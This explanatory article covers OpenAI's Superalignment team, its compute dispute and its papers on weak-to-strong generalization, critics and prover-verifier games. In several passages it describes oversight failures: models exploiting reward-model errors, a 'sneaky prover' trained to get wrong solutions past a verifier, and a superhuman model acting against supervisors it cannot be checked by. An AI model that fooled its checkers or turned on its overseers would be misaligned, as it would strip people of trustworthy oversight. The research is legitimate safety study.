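# What OpenAI's Superalignment Team Produced: Weak-to-Strong Generalization and the Fast Grants

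## The team, its four-year goal and its publications

Superalignment was a research team at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from July 2023 to May 2024. It studied how to get AI systems much smarter than humans to do what humans intend, a problem OpenAI also called superalignment. OpenAI gave the team four years but closed it after a little over ten months. The team produced six items. In December 2023 it released a paper on training strong models with labels from weaker ones and launched a $10 million grants program. It released a software tool for examining small language models in March 2024, and three more papers came out after OpenAI had closed the team.

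### Training on human ratings

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of writing to predict what comes next. The model can then continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. So the developers fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behavior they want.

OpenAI also used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train ChatGPT. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and paid raters compare them. The developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score $r$. In the usual form, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))})$, so a rater is more likely to prefer the higher-scoring answer when the gap in scores is bigger. The developers then train the original model, by trial and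 error, to write answers that score well. They need the reward model because this training takes far more judgments than people could supply.

All this depends on judging being easier than doing. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that people can usually evaluate an AI's output faster than they could produce an ideal one. But a rater who cannot find the bug in a program will rate it as highly as a sound one, and the reward model will learn the mistake. Training then pushes hard toward whatever scores well, so the model can exploit any error that raters make consistently. This would happen all the time with a model that knows more than every available rater.

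Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge AI output too complex for them to judge alone, often by using another AI model. For example, one model might list the errors in another's program so that the rater only has to check the list. The December 2023 paper took a different approach, which was to supervise only the tasks that people can judge and study how the model carries that training over to the rest.

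### The plan of July 2023

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, announced the team on 5 July 2023 in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They believed that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and that nobody had a way to steer or control it. They wrote that RLHF would not be enough, because humans could not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. In a footnote they added that other assumptions might also fail, such as the assumption that a model cannot detect and undermine its own supervision during training. Their goal was to solve the core technical problems in four years, which included producing evidence that would convince other researchers. Most of OpenAI's existing alignment team joined, according to a tweet by Leike that appears in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at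 Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

Sutskever and Leike wanted to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, run it on vast amounts of compute, and have it help align later systems. The AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) added in its summary of the plan that the automated researcher had to be trustworthy. Anthropic, a rival lab, has since tried automated researchers of its own.

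Reaching this goal would take three pieces of work. The team needed a training method, based on scalable oversight and generalization, for tasks that humans find hard to evaluate. It also needed to check the resulting model by automating the search for bad behavior and for warning signs in the model's internal workings. Finally, it planned to train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to test whether the checks would catch them.

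The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, welcomed the resources and the stated willingness to change course, but could not see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem any easier. His objection has some merit, because an automated alignment researcher is useful only if people can tell good alignment research from bad, and human judgment of that is unreliable. But the plan first aims for a system of about human ability, which people have a better chance of checking than a superintelligence.

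### The 20% pledge

Sutskever and Leike also promised compute, meaning time on the specialized chips that train and run AI models. Over four years, OpenAI would dedicate 20% of the compute it had already secured to superintelligence alignment. They did not say that all of it would go to the team, which they called their "chief basic research bet", and they expected many other teams to contribute. Some of the press treated the pledge as the team's budget. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the team would receive 20%, and wrongly described this as a share of all the compute OpenAI would have over the four years.

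The team did not get close to 20%, six people familiar with its work told Fortune's Jeremy Kahn. Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) reported that OpenAI set compute budgets each quarter and let researchers ask for more in between, but that its leadership routinely turned down the team's extra requests. One of the six said nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

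A more exact figure came out in April 2026, when Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in The New Yorker. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, four people who worked on or closely with the team put its actual share at 1–2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for work that made money.

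OpenAI maintains that it never broke the promise. In the summer of 2024, a group of US senators asked Altman what share of its computing resources OpenAI was giving to AI safety research, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep to its 20% commitment over multiple years, NDTV reported. Altman then posted that the commitment covered safety efforts "across the entire company".

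The founding announcement supports half of this argument, since it left room for other teams. But the 20% was for aligning superintelligence, which Sutskever and Leike described as an addition to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT. Counting all safety work toward the pledge makes it much easier to keep. The 1 to 2% would technically fit the most generous reading of the pledge, in which nearly all the compute was saved for the fourth year, but Murati's reported answer to Leike makes it hard to believe that anyone was planning for that.

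The shortage of compute seems to have limited the team's output, but time matters at least as much, because the team had only ten months of a planned forty-eight. After resigning, Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute and that the research was getting harder to do. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute had blocked the more ambitious ideas, though the article does not name an experiment that the team had to drop. Five sources said the trouble got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Altman and the staff forced his return. Another said it had been there from the start. Sutskever played no part in running the team after that episode, so it also lost the one member with enough standing to argue for its budget. These accounts are mostly anonymous and come from people close to the side that lost the budget dispute, but they agree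 with each other and with Leike, who spoke under his own name.

### The end of the team

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in mid-May 2024, and Leike wrote at the time that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The company then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other groups. John Schulman, another cofounder, took over Leike's role, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team*.

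Several AI safety experts told Aaron Holmes of The Information that walling the team off from the rest of OpenAI's research might have been a mistake all along, partly because it set up an us-versus-them dynamic. Holmes also saw some merit in the concerns of the change's critics, since the new structure seemed to put more power directly under Altman. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made an argument related to the experts' in their reply to Leike, which emphasized rigorous testing of the models then in development. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI researcher, was much harsher. He argued that people who believe in an impending catastrophe grow more extreme together until their organization pushes them aside. That theory fits badly with the choice of Schulman, who thought human-level AI was possible within two or three years and was open to slowing down if it came early.

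The papers give some support to the integration argument. The critic models, described below, depended on ChatGPT's raters, data and training pipeline, so a team with no ties to the product could hardly have built them.

### The Transformer Debugger, March 2024

The Superalignment team's next release after December 2023 was a software tool for tracing how a small language model arrives at a particular output. Dan Mossing, Steven Bills, Henk Tillman and colleagues presented it in *Transformer Debugger* (2024), a post of 12 March. The user enters a prompt and asks, for example, why the model chose one word over another. The tool identifies the internal components that contributed, shows automatically written explanations of what activates each one, and traces the connections between them. The user can also intervene in the computation and see how the output changes. All of this can be done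 before writing any code.

Mossing and colleagues demonstrate the tool in videos on GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, using a task where the model must work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. They give no benchmark score for how much faster or more accurate the tool makes an investigation. InfoQ (2024) reported that the release also included code for running GPT-2 models and a collection of the text examples that activate each component most strongly. William Saunders, posting as William S, says the tool came from a group of four that he managed on the team. He had resigned a month before it came out.

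### Sparse autoencoders, June 2024

The individual units of a language model are hard to interpret because each usually responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network trained to re-express the model's internal state as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Researchers hope that each item, called a "latent", stands for one recognizable concept. They had mostly trained small autoencoders on small models, but in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) wanted one big enough for GPT-4.

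Their main change was to how the network stays sparse. Earlier versions added a penalty to the training objective for every active latent, and the penalty had the side effect of shrinking all the activations toward zero. Gao and colleagues instead keep the $k$ largest latents and set the others to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

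Here $x$ is the model's internal state at one point in a text, $z$ is the list of latents and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The network learns the matrices $W$ and the offset $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ by minimizing the squared error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$. The other difficulty was dead latents, which stop activating during training and never recover. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died. With different initial weights and an extra training term that reactivates dead latents, only 7% died in the largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens (word fragments) of GPT-4 activations.

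To see how much of GPT-4 this captured, the team replaced the model's internal state at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how well the altered model predicted text. It did about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. That is a big loss, and the team deserves credit for leading with it, because a measure that earlier researchers had used would have given a score of 98.2%. That measure compares the reconstruction with wiping out the layer entirely, which does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good. The team also acknowledges that many of the latents, especially in GPT-4, still respond to more than one thing.

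Gao and colleagues credit the "Superalignment Interpretability team" on the paper's first page. In the acknowledgments, they thank Sutskever and Leike for leading it, and a colleague for supporting the work after the two left. They released their code and autoencoders for GPT-2 small, and other researchers soon used the method. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, from August 2024, applied top-k autoencoders to numerical summaries of astronomy and computer science abstracts, and found that error fell along a power law as the number of latents grew, much as it had for GPT-4.

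### Critics that find bugs, June 2024

The critic paper is the team's most direct attempt at scalable oversight. OpenAI's earlier *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) showed that model-written critiques of text summaries helped human evaluators find many more flaws. McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code and to the raters who were producing ChatGPT's training data.

The researchers needed code with bugs in known places, so they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. Each contractor described the bug as if in a code review and checked that an existing critic model missed it at least one time in three. The same contractor then rated several critiques of the altered code, knowing what a good one should mention. The researchers used these ratings to train a reward model, which they then used to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4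 that takes a question and an answer and comments on the faulty passages.

CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each critique, so they were making a serious effort, although McAleese and colleagues say that better human reviewers surely exist. On inserted bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. On naturally occurring bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time, but it is unclear what those critiques were compared with. The paper's abstract gives human critiques as the comparison, while OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives ChatGPT's.

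CriticGPT has a major weakness: it reports bugs that don't exist. A critique that lists more problems is more likely to catch the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by searching over 28 candidate critiques with an adjustable bonus for length. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer false bugs than the model alone and caught about as many real ones. Raters preferred these joint critiques to those of unassisted people more than 60% of the time.

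The team also tried the critic on ChatGPT training examples that a first rater had called flawless, most of which didn't involve code. When the critic flagged a problem, a human who read the critique judged the answer substantially worse than its rating in 24% of cases. A second rater working without critiques did so only 6% of the time. The gap probably overstates how much the critiques helped, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, while the 6% seems to cover flawless-rated answers in general.

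McAleese and colleagues did not run the most important experiment, which would be to train one model on ratings that people made with the critic's help and another on ratings made without it, then compare the code the two models write. They say it was too expensive. They assume that catching more bugs yields a better model, and they admit that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own. The code in their tests was also short, usually a single snippet, whereas AI agents in 2026 work on multi-file projects. They describe the paper as joint work of the "superalignment scalable oversight team". By the time it appeared, OpenAI was starting to build similar critics into its rating process.

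### Provers and verifiers, July 2024

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) begin *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* with a model they trained on grade-school math problems and rewarded only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its written solutions grew longer and stranger until they were largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), human checkers with 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from the less heavily trained model.

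The remedy is a game between a strong model, the prover, and a verifier with about a thousandth of its training compute. In each round, the researchers first train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, then train the prover in two roles. Both roles earn reward for solutions that the verifier rates highly, but the "helpful" prover's solutions must be correct and the "sneaky" prover's must be incorrect. The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's training data for the next round, so the same trick stops working and the prover has to find a subtler one. Real models only approximate the ideal result, in which the helpful prover is always right, the verifier always accepts its solutions, and no prover of the same kind can get a wrong solution past the verifier.

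After several rounds, the sneaky prover needed much more training to find a wrong solution that passed. The helpful prover's solutions stayed readable, and human checkers judged them as accurately as they had judged the original model's. But the method improved accuracy only about half as much as training on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax" and suspect that it could be lower if one model solved the problem and a second wrote up the solution.

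People benefit even though no human judgments of readability went into the training. The small verifier took the place of those judgments, much as a weak model stands in for human supervisors in the December 2023 paper. The verifier's size matters a good deal. When it was ten times smaller still, training became unstable, and when it was as large as the prover, it stopped getting harder to fool and the solutions were hard to read. The evidence on people is thin in places. The finding that sneaky solutions got harder for humans to spot comes from a pilot study that its authors consider flawed.

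The method also requires an answer key, which exists for grade-school math but not for the problems that worried Sutskever and Leike. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that legibility learned on checkable problems will carry over to uncheckable ones, but they did not test this. The sneaky prover is the closest any of these papers comes to the last part of the 2023 plan, in which the team would train misaligned models on purpose.

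According to the paper, the "Superalignment Games team" carried out the project. OpenAI published it on 17 July 2024, two months after the Superalignment team had ended. By late August, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Yuri Burda, who co-wrote the paper, had left OpenAI, as had Jeffrey Wu of the autoencoder paper, Steven Bills of the Transformer Debugger, and Schulman, who had taken over from Leike only in May. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, listed these departures in an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). He counted about 16 people still working on the safety of future, more powerful systems, down from roughly 30, and said that some former Superalignment members had moved to other teams where they could continue similar projects.

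## The weak-to-strong experiments of December 2023

The team published its best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), on 14 December 2023. Nobody could test how well people supervise a model much smarter than themselves, because no such model existed yet. The team therefore used a small language model to supervise a much larger one, with the small model standing in for the human and the larger one for the superhuman model. Leike credits Collin Burns with the idea in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a commentary on the paper.

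The team used the term "weak-to-strong generalization" for cases where a large model does better than the small model that labeled its training data. Training on the small model's answers teaches the large model to copy the mistakes too, which might keep it from doing any better. Burns and colleagues hoped it would do better because of what it had already learned in pretraining. A model that can write complicated code, for example, probably also has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. If so, the small model's labels only have to indicate which task people want done, rather than teach it, and fairly unreliable labels might be enough for that.

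### Three training runs and one score

Each experiment takes three training runs. The researchers first fine-tune a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels for half of a dataset, and have it label the other half. They then fine-tune a large model, the strong student, on those labels. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, and its score is the strong ceiling. The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

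$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{weak supervisor's score}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor's score}}$$

In a made-up example, the supervisor gets 70% of test questions right, the student 76% and the ceiling model 85%. The student has gained 6 of a possible 15 percentage points, so the PGR is 0.4, or 40%. The PGR would be 0 if the student only matched its supervisor, and negative if it did worse.

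A student model with a high PGR can still make many errors. In *Weak to Strong Generalization*, a talk that OpenAI posted in February 2024, Burns and Izmailov (2024) gave a real example in which the GPT-2-level supervisor scored about 62% and GPT-4's ceiling was about 90%. With a PGR of 80% on that task, the student would score about 84%, so it would get about 16% of the questions wrong, compared with about 10% for the ceiling model.

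### The models and the tasks

All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family, meaning they had been pretrained but not trained on human ratings. They shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. "GPT-2-level" refers to a size in this series, which does not include the GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 models that OpenAI released.

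The researchers used 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text, and turned them into yes/no questions. For example, they split each multiple-choice question into separate questions about whether each candidate answer was correct. They balanced the datasets so that guessing would score 50%. The student was trained on the weak supervisor's probabilities, which reflected how confident the supervisor was in each label.

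The chess puzzles were harder to solve by guessing because the model had to write out the single best move in a position. The supervisor and the student each trained on 50,000 puzzles. For the third task, reward modeling, the team used the comparisons that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models.

### Training on the weak labels alone

The student beat its supervisor in almost every combination of model sizes and tasks. On the language datasets, PGR was above 20% even when the supervisor was tiny and the student huge. It rose with the size of either model and was often above 50% for the largest students.

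In chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, which is a bad sign for a method meant for superhuman models. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same base model without fine-tuning. PGR doesn't measure this loss because it compares the student with its supervisor, not with the base model before fine-tuning.

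The results were worst in reward modeling, where the students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student.

### The auxiliary confidence loss

The team's most successful fix lets the student hold to its own view when it disagrees with the weak label. Ordinary training minimizes the cross-entropy, written CE, which is a penalty for the mismatch between the student's prediction and the label. Burns and colleagues added a second penalty, for the mismatch between the student's prediction and a rounded-off version of that same prediction:

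$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the student's probability that the answer to question $x$ is yes, and $f_w(x)$ is the weak supervisor's. The rounded prediction $\hat f_t(x)$ is 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the student's own predictions count. It rises from zero over the first 20% of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest, presumably so that the student learns the task from the weak labels before its own predictions count for much.

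The formula amounts to training the student toward a weighted average of the supervisor's prediction and the student's own thresholded prediction, $(1-\alpha)f_w(x) + \alpha\hat f_t(x)$. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the supervisor gives yes a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which is above the threshold and so counts as 1. Ordinary training would pull the student down toward 0.3. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the target is $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$, so the student's answer stays yes and its probability rises slightly.

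Reinforcing the student's own predictions this strongly could lead it to answer yes to everything. To prevent that, the researchers reset the threshold for each batch of examples so that exactly half of the student's predictions round to yes. This works because they had balanced the datasets between yes and no answers, and they say it is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers. The adjustment made little difference for most datasets and pairs of models, but it helped a lot in a few cases.

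With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student came close to the strong ceiling. For smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than ordinary training. It also hurt performance on two or three of the 22 datasets. Burns and Izmailov said these tended to be datasets where bigger models did not reliably do better even with correct labels. The loss did not help with reward modeling.

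At the talk, an audience member worried about the confidence loss, a training term that encourages the strong model to put its own intuition first. Burns replied that in practice the supervisor would probably be human, and that the aim was to communicate the desired behavior to the strong model. That doesn't settle the worry, because the confidence loss amplifies whatever the strong model already leans toward. This is useful if the model has understood the task, but harmful if it has confidently learned a different one.

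### Bootstrapping and generative fine-tuning

On chess puzzles, student models did well when the supervisor was close to them in size, so the team tried crossing a large gap in small steps. This is called bootstrapping, an old idea in alignment in which people align a slightly superhuman model, use it to align a smarter one, and so on. In the experiment, a small model labeled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which labeled a fresh set for a larger one still. The chain had two intermediate models before the final student.

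Accuracy now kept rising with student size instead of leveling off as before. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping helped only a little on the language datasets and not at all in reward modeling. This makes sense because PGR did not fall in those tasks as the gap widened, so there was less to gain from splitting the gap into smaller steps.

For reward modeling, the researchers suspected that base models don't naturally represent which answer a rater would prefer. So they first trained the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, including both good and bad answers but not the ratings, and then fine-tuned it on the weak labels. The first step, called generative fine-tuning, raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, measured against a ceiling model that had received the same extra training. However, some of the answers came from humans or stronger models, so the student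 may have picked up some knowledge from them.

When the researchers also stopped training at the point where the student scored best against the correct labels, PGR reached 30 to 40%. They call this cheating, since nobody would have those labels for a real superhuman model. Without it, the best reward-modeling result was probably between 20 and 30%.

Many other standard techniques did not help, including stronger regularization, averaging the model's weights over training, and a loss function designed for noisy labels. Discarding the supervisor's least confident labels helped only when label accuracy was very low, around 60%. The team did not tune these methods carefully, so better versions might work.

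### Why the student beats its supervisor

With unlimited data and training time, a student trained only on weak labels should copy its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. The experiments began to show this in reward modeling, where, if the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had finished one pass through the training data. On the language datasets, cheating by using the true labels to choose the best stopping point raised PGR by about 15 percentage points over training to the end. Part of the benefit of weak supervision therefore depends on limiting how long the student trains on it.

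The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, and the confidence loss reduced this agreement mainly on questions the supervisors got wrong. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, which surprised the researchers because a larger model has more capacity to fit any labels, including wrong ones.

The kind of errors a supervisor makes also affects how much the student improves on it. In one test, the team trained a student on labels with random errors, and the student was far more accurate than the labels. In another, the supervisor was a cut-down version of the student that used only some of the same internal features. The student could then reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly, and it gained little, even though the labels were as accurate as those in the first test.

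The researchers also tested the student with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads an answer off a model's internal state without changing the model. Probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% on a subset of the language datasets, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels reached 82%. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained the probe on correct ones, the probe reached 78%. Fine-tuning on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to read off, closing 6 of the 10 points between the probe and full fine-tuning. This probe was also more accurate than the student's own answers after ordinary weak-to-strong training, so the right answers could be read more reliably from the student's internal state than from its output. The method isn't usable as it stands because the probe needs correct labels, but a probe trained without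 them might be.

All this fits the view that weak labels mostly draw out what the student already knows. That view may not be the full explanation, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributed part of the gain to knowledge the student picks up from the supervisor.

The team also trained models on only easy examples with correct labels, which is closer to what people might do in practice. Models trained on easy chess puzzles improved on average, and often on puzzles somewhat harder than those they had trained on. On the hardest puzzles, they did no better than base models without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. Large models did better on the language datasets, where training on easy examples often carried over well to harder ones.

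### How far the analogy holds

Students may resist copying their supervisor only when the supervisor is a small model. Language models learn from human writing, so a superhuman model would probably be very good at predicting what a human rater would say, and it could fit its training labels perfectly by giving the rater's answers. The students in these experiments had never learned to predict what a smaller model would say.

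Burns and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding the supervisor's label to every question, which made copying trivial. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, though the loss still helped noticeably on several datasets. This is an extreme case, since a human's judgment won't usually be in the prompt. But it shows that the good language results depend on the supervisor being hard for the student to imitate, and there is little reason to expect that a superhuman model would have trouble imitating its human supervisors.

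The other big difference is pretraining leakage. GPT-4's pretraining data probably included questions like those in the language datasets, along with good human answers. On many of the datasets, prompting the largest models with just five correctly labeled examples worked about as well as fine-tuning them, which suggests that this knowledge was easy to bring out. A superhuman model's most important knowledge might never have appeared in any human text, and could be much harder to bring out.

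To address this, the team ran an experiment with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which sorted photographs into 1,000 categories with 56.6% accuracy. The students were built on DINO models, which learn from images without labels and so had not been trained on the categories. The researchers left the DINO models unchanged and trained only a linear probe on AlexNet's labels. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 58%. A stronger one reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 42%.

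So label leakage can't be the only reason weak supervision works. The experiment is much weaker evidence about superhuman knowledge, because the categories are ordinary things that people can recognize in a photo. Pretraining clearly matters. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes its role mathematically.

The reward-modeling experiments also did not include reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues measured how often a reward model picked the answer that raters preferred, but never trained another model to score well on it. A reward model with a good PGR could still have errors that a model trained this way would learn to exploit. Leike wrote in his commentary that the reward model's robustness to such training was an important question the team had not yet studied.

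Leike was also uneasy about using weak-to-strong training on tasks where nobody can check the results, which he called a "leap of faith". A superhuman model would probably recognize when people were taking that leap, and that would be a natural time for it to act against them. He preferred to use the method alongside scalable oversight, for example as a second check on a model trained some other way. The paper assumes that base models will not be deceptive to begin with.

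The researchers checked their methods against the correct labels many times during development, which is how they knew to keep the confidence loss and drop the methods that failed. They held back GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets, a sensible guard against tuning a method to particular data. But people supervising a superhuman model would have no correct labels for the tasks that matter most, and would have to choose a method by how well it worked on other tasks. Wen, Qiu and colleagues relied on correct labels even more heavily in a later paper, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, where they let AI agents submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked.

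OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement of the paper, opened by claiming that a GPT-2-level model could elicit most of GPT-4's capabilities, "close to GPT‑3.5‑level performance". Further down, OpenAI more cautiously placed the student between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and acknowledged that the method did not work on ChatGPT preference data. The opening claim holds for yes/no language questions. Reward modeling is the only one of the three tasks that is a step in aligning ChatGPT, and students given ordinary training recovered about a tenth of the gap on it.

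Burns and colleagues took the poor reward-modeling result as evidence that RLHF without further work "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models". The version of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* for the ICML machine learning conference (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2024) changed "will likely" to "may". The softer wording fits the evidence better, since the experiments tested only the reward model and not the training that follows it.

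## How later experiments and theory tested the idea

OpenAI released code along with the 2023 paper, and other researchers soon repeated the experiments on models that anyone can download. The student models usually outperformed their weaker supervisors in these experiments too. Finding a method that reliably increases that margin has been much harder.

### Replication on open models

In 2024 EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, repeated the language experiments on the original datasets and a few more, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the supervisor and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the student. Every model scored almost perfectly on four of the datasets, leaving no meaningful gap to measure. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 others. The researchers decided when to stop training by checking the student against held-back weak labels, so the stopping point didn't depend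 on correct answers.

In EleutherAI's tests, the auxiliary confidence loss, which lets the student keep its own confident answers, beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the margins were small enough to be due to chance ($p = 0.135$ on one test and $0.079$ on another). EleutherAI also tried having the student relabel its own training data and training a fresh copy on the result, dropping the 10% of weak labels that looked most suspicious given the student's internal state, and training only on questions the student had low confidence on. None of these methods helped consistently.

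This doesn't contradict the 2023 result. The confidence loss produced its big gains when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4. By EleutherAI's estimate, it had made little difference for pairs of models close in size to the two EleutherAI tested. EleutherAI suspects that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks.

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found that a student could recover more of the performance gap when trained partly on its own answers. They first trained the student to predict whether it could answer a question correctly. If the predicted probability was above 0.8, they used the student's own answer as the training label. Otherwise they used the weak label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions. The table gives the performance gap recovered (PGR), in percent, for a 14-billion-parameter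 Qwen student on science questions (SciQ), reading comprehension (BoolQ) and common sense (CosmosQA).

| Supervisor | Training method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ordinary | 46 | 4 | 21 |
| GPT-2 | Confidence loss | 61 | −11 | 27 |
| GPT-2 | Selective | 65 | 15 | 35 |
| Qwen 1.8B | Ordinary | 45 | 18 | 21 |
| Qwen 1.8B | Confidence loss | 59 | 33 | 21 |
| Qwen 1.8B | Selective | 71 | 41 | 45 |

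The confidence loss helps on science questions with either supervisor, but on BoolQ with GPT-2 as the supervisor, the student does worse than its supervisor. The selective method scores highest in every column. Most of its advantage seems to come from estimating which questions the student can already answer. Without that step, PGR on CosmosQA with the Qwen supervisor fell from 45% back to 21%.

But to learn when it is right, the student needs questions with known answers. Lang and colleagues took these from other datasets and showed that the skill carries over, for example from science questions to math. People supervising a superhuman model could train it on questions they can check, but they would have to trust its judgment of its own answers on the ones they can't.

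### Why a student can beat its teacher

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tie the student's gain to how much it disagrees with its supervisor. Write $E(a,b)$ for the average squared difference between two sets of predictions. Under their assumptions,

$$E(\text{student}, \text{truth}) \le E(\text{supervisor}, \text{truth}) - E(\text{student}, \text{supervisor})$$

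With invented numbers, if the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12.

The proof is geometric and treats each possible way of labeling the questions as a point in space. The student can't reach every point, because training changes only its final layer and leaves its pretrained representation of the questions fixed. The proof assumes that the region the student can reach contains the true labeling and is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. The weak labels typically lie outside this region, because the supervisor makes mistakes that don't fit the student's representation.

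Training moves the student to the point in its region closest to the weak labels. The lines from that point to the truth and to the weak labels form an angle of at least 90 degrees. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared distance from the weak labels to the truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each, which gives the inequality.

If the student can match the weak labels exactly, its disagreement with them is zero, and so is the guaranteed gain. This agrees with the 2023 test in which a student gained little from a supervisor whose errors it could reproduce. Charikar and colleagues also note that the gain grew with the disagreement in the original experiments.

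Researchers can measure the disagreement between student and supervisor without knowing any correct answers, which would make it useful for evaluating superhuman models. But the inequality holds only if the student is able to learn the correct answers, and nobody can confirm that without knowing them. A student with a bad representation would disagree with its supervisor too. The proof also fits the 2023 image experiment better than the language experiments, because the researchers trained only a linear probe for the former and fine-tuned the whole model for the latter.

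Yao and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it possible for the student to learn the correct answer. In their simplified model, the correct answer depends on one direction in a space with $d$ dimensions. Pretraining finds the direction along which the data vary most, and fine-tuning starts from there. A student without pretraining starts in a random direction, which is almost perpendicular to the right one when $d$ is large. This student makes essentially no progress, even with correct labels, if the amount of training data grows only in proportion to $d$.

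A pretrained student can start close enough to the right direction for training to help. At distance $r$ from the truth, the pull toward it is at least $\mu r^2 - \phi r$, where $\mu$ measures how strongly correct labels would pull the student in and $\phi$ bounds the bias from the supervisor's errors. This pull is positive when $r > \phi/\mu$, so the student improves at first and then levels off at a distance that depends on how bad the supervisor is.

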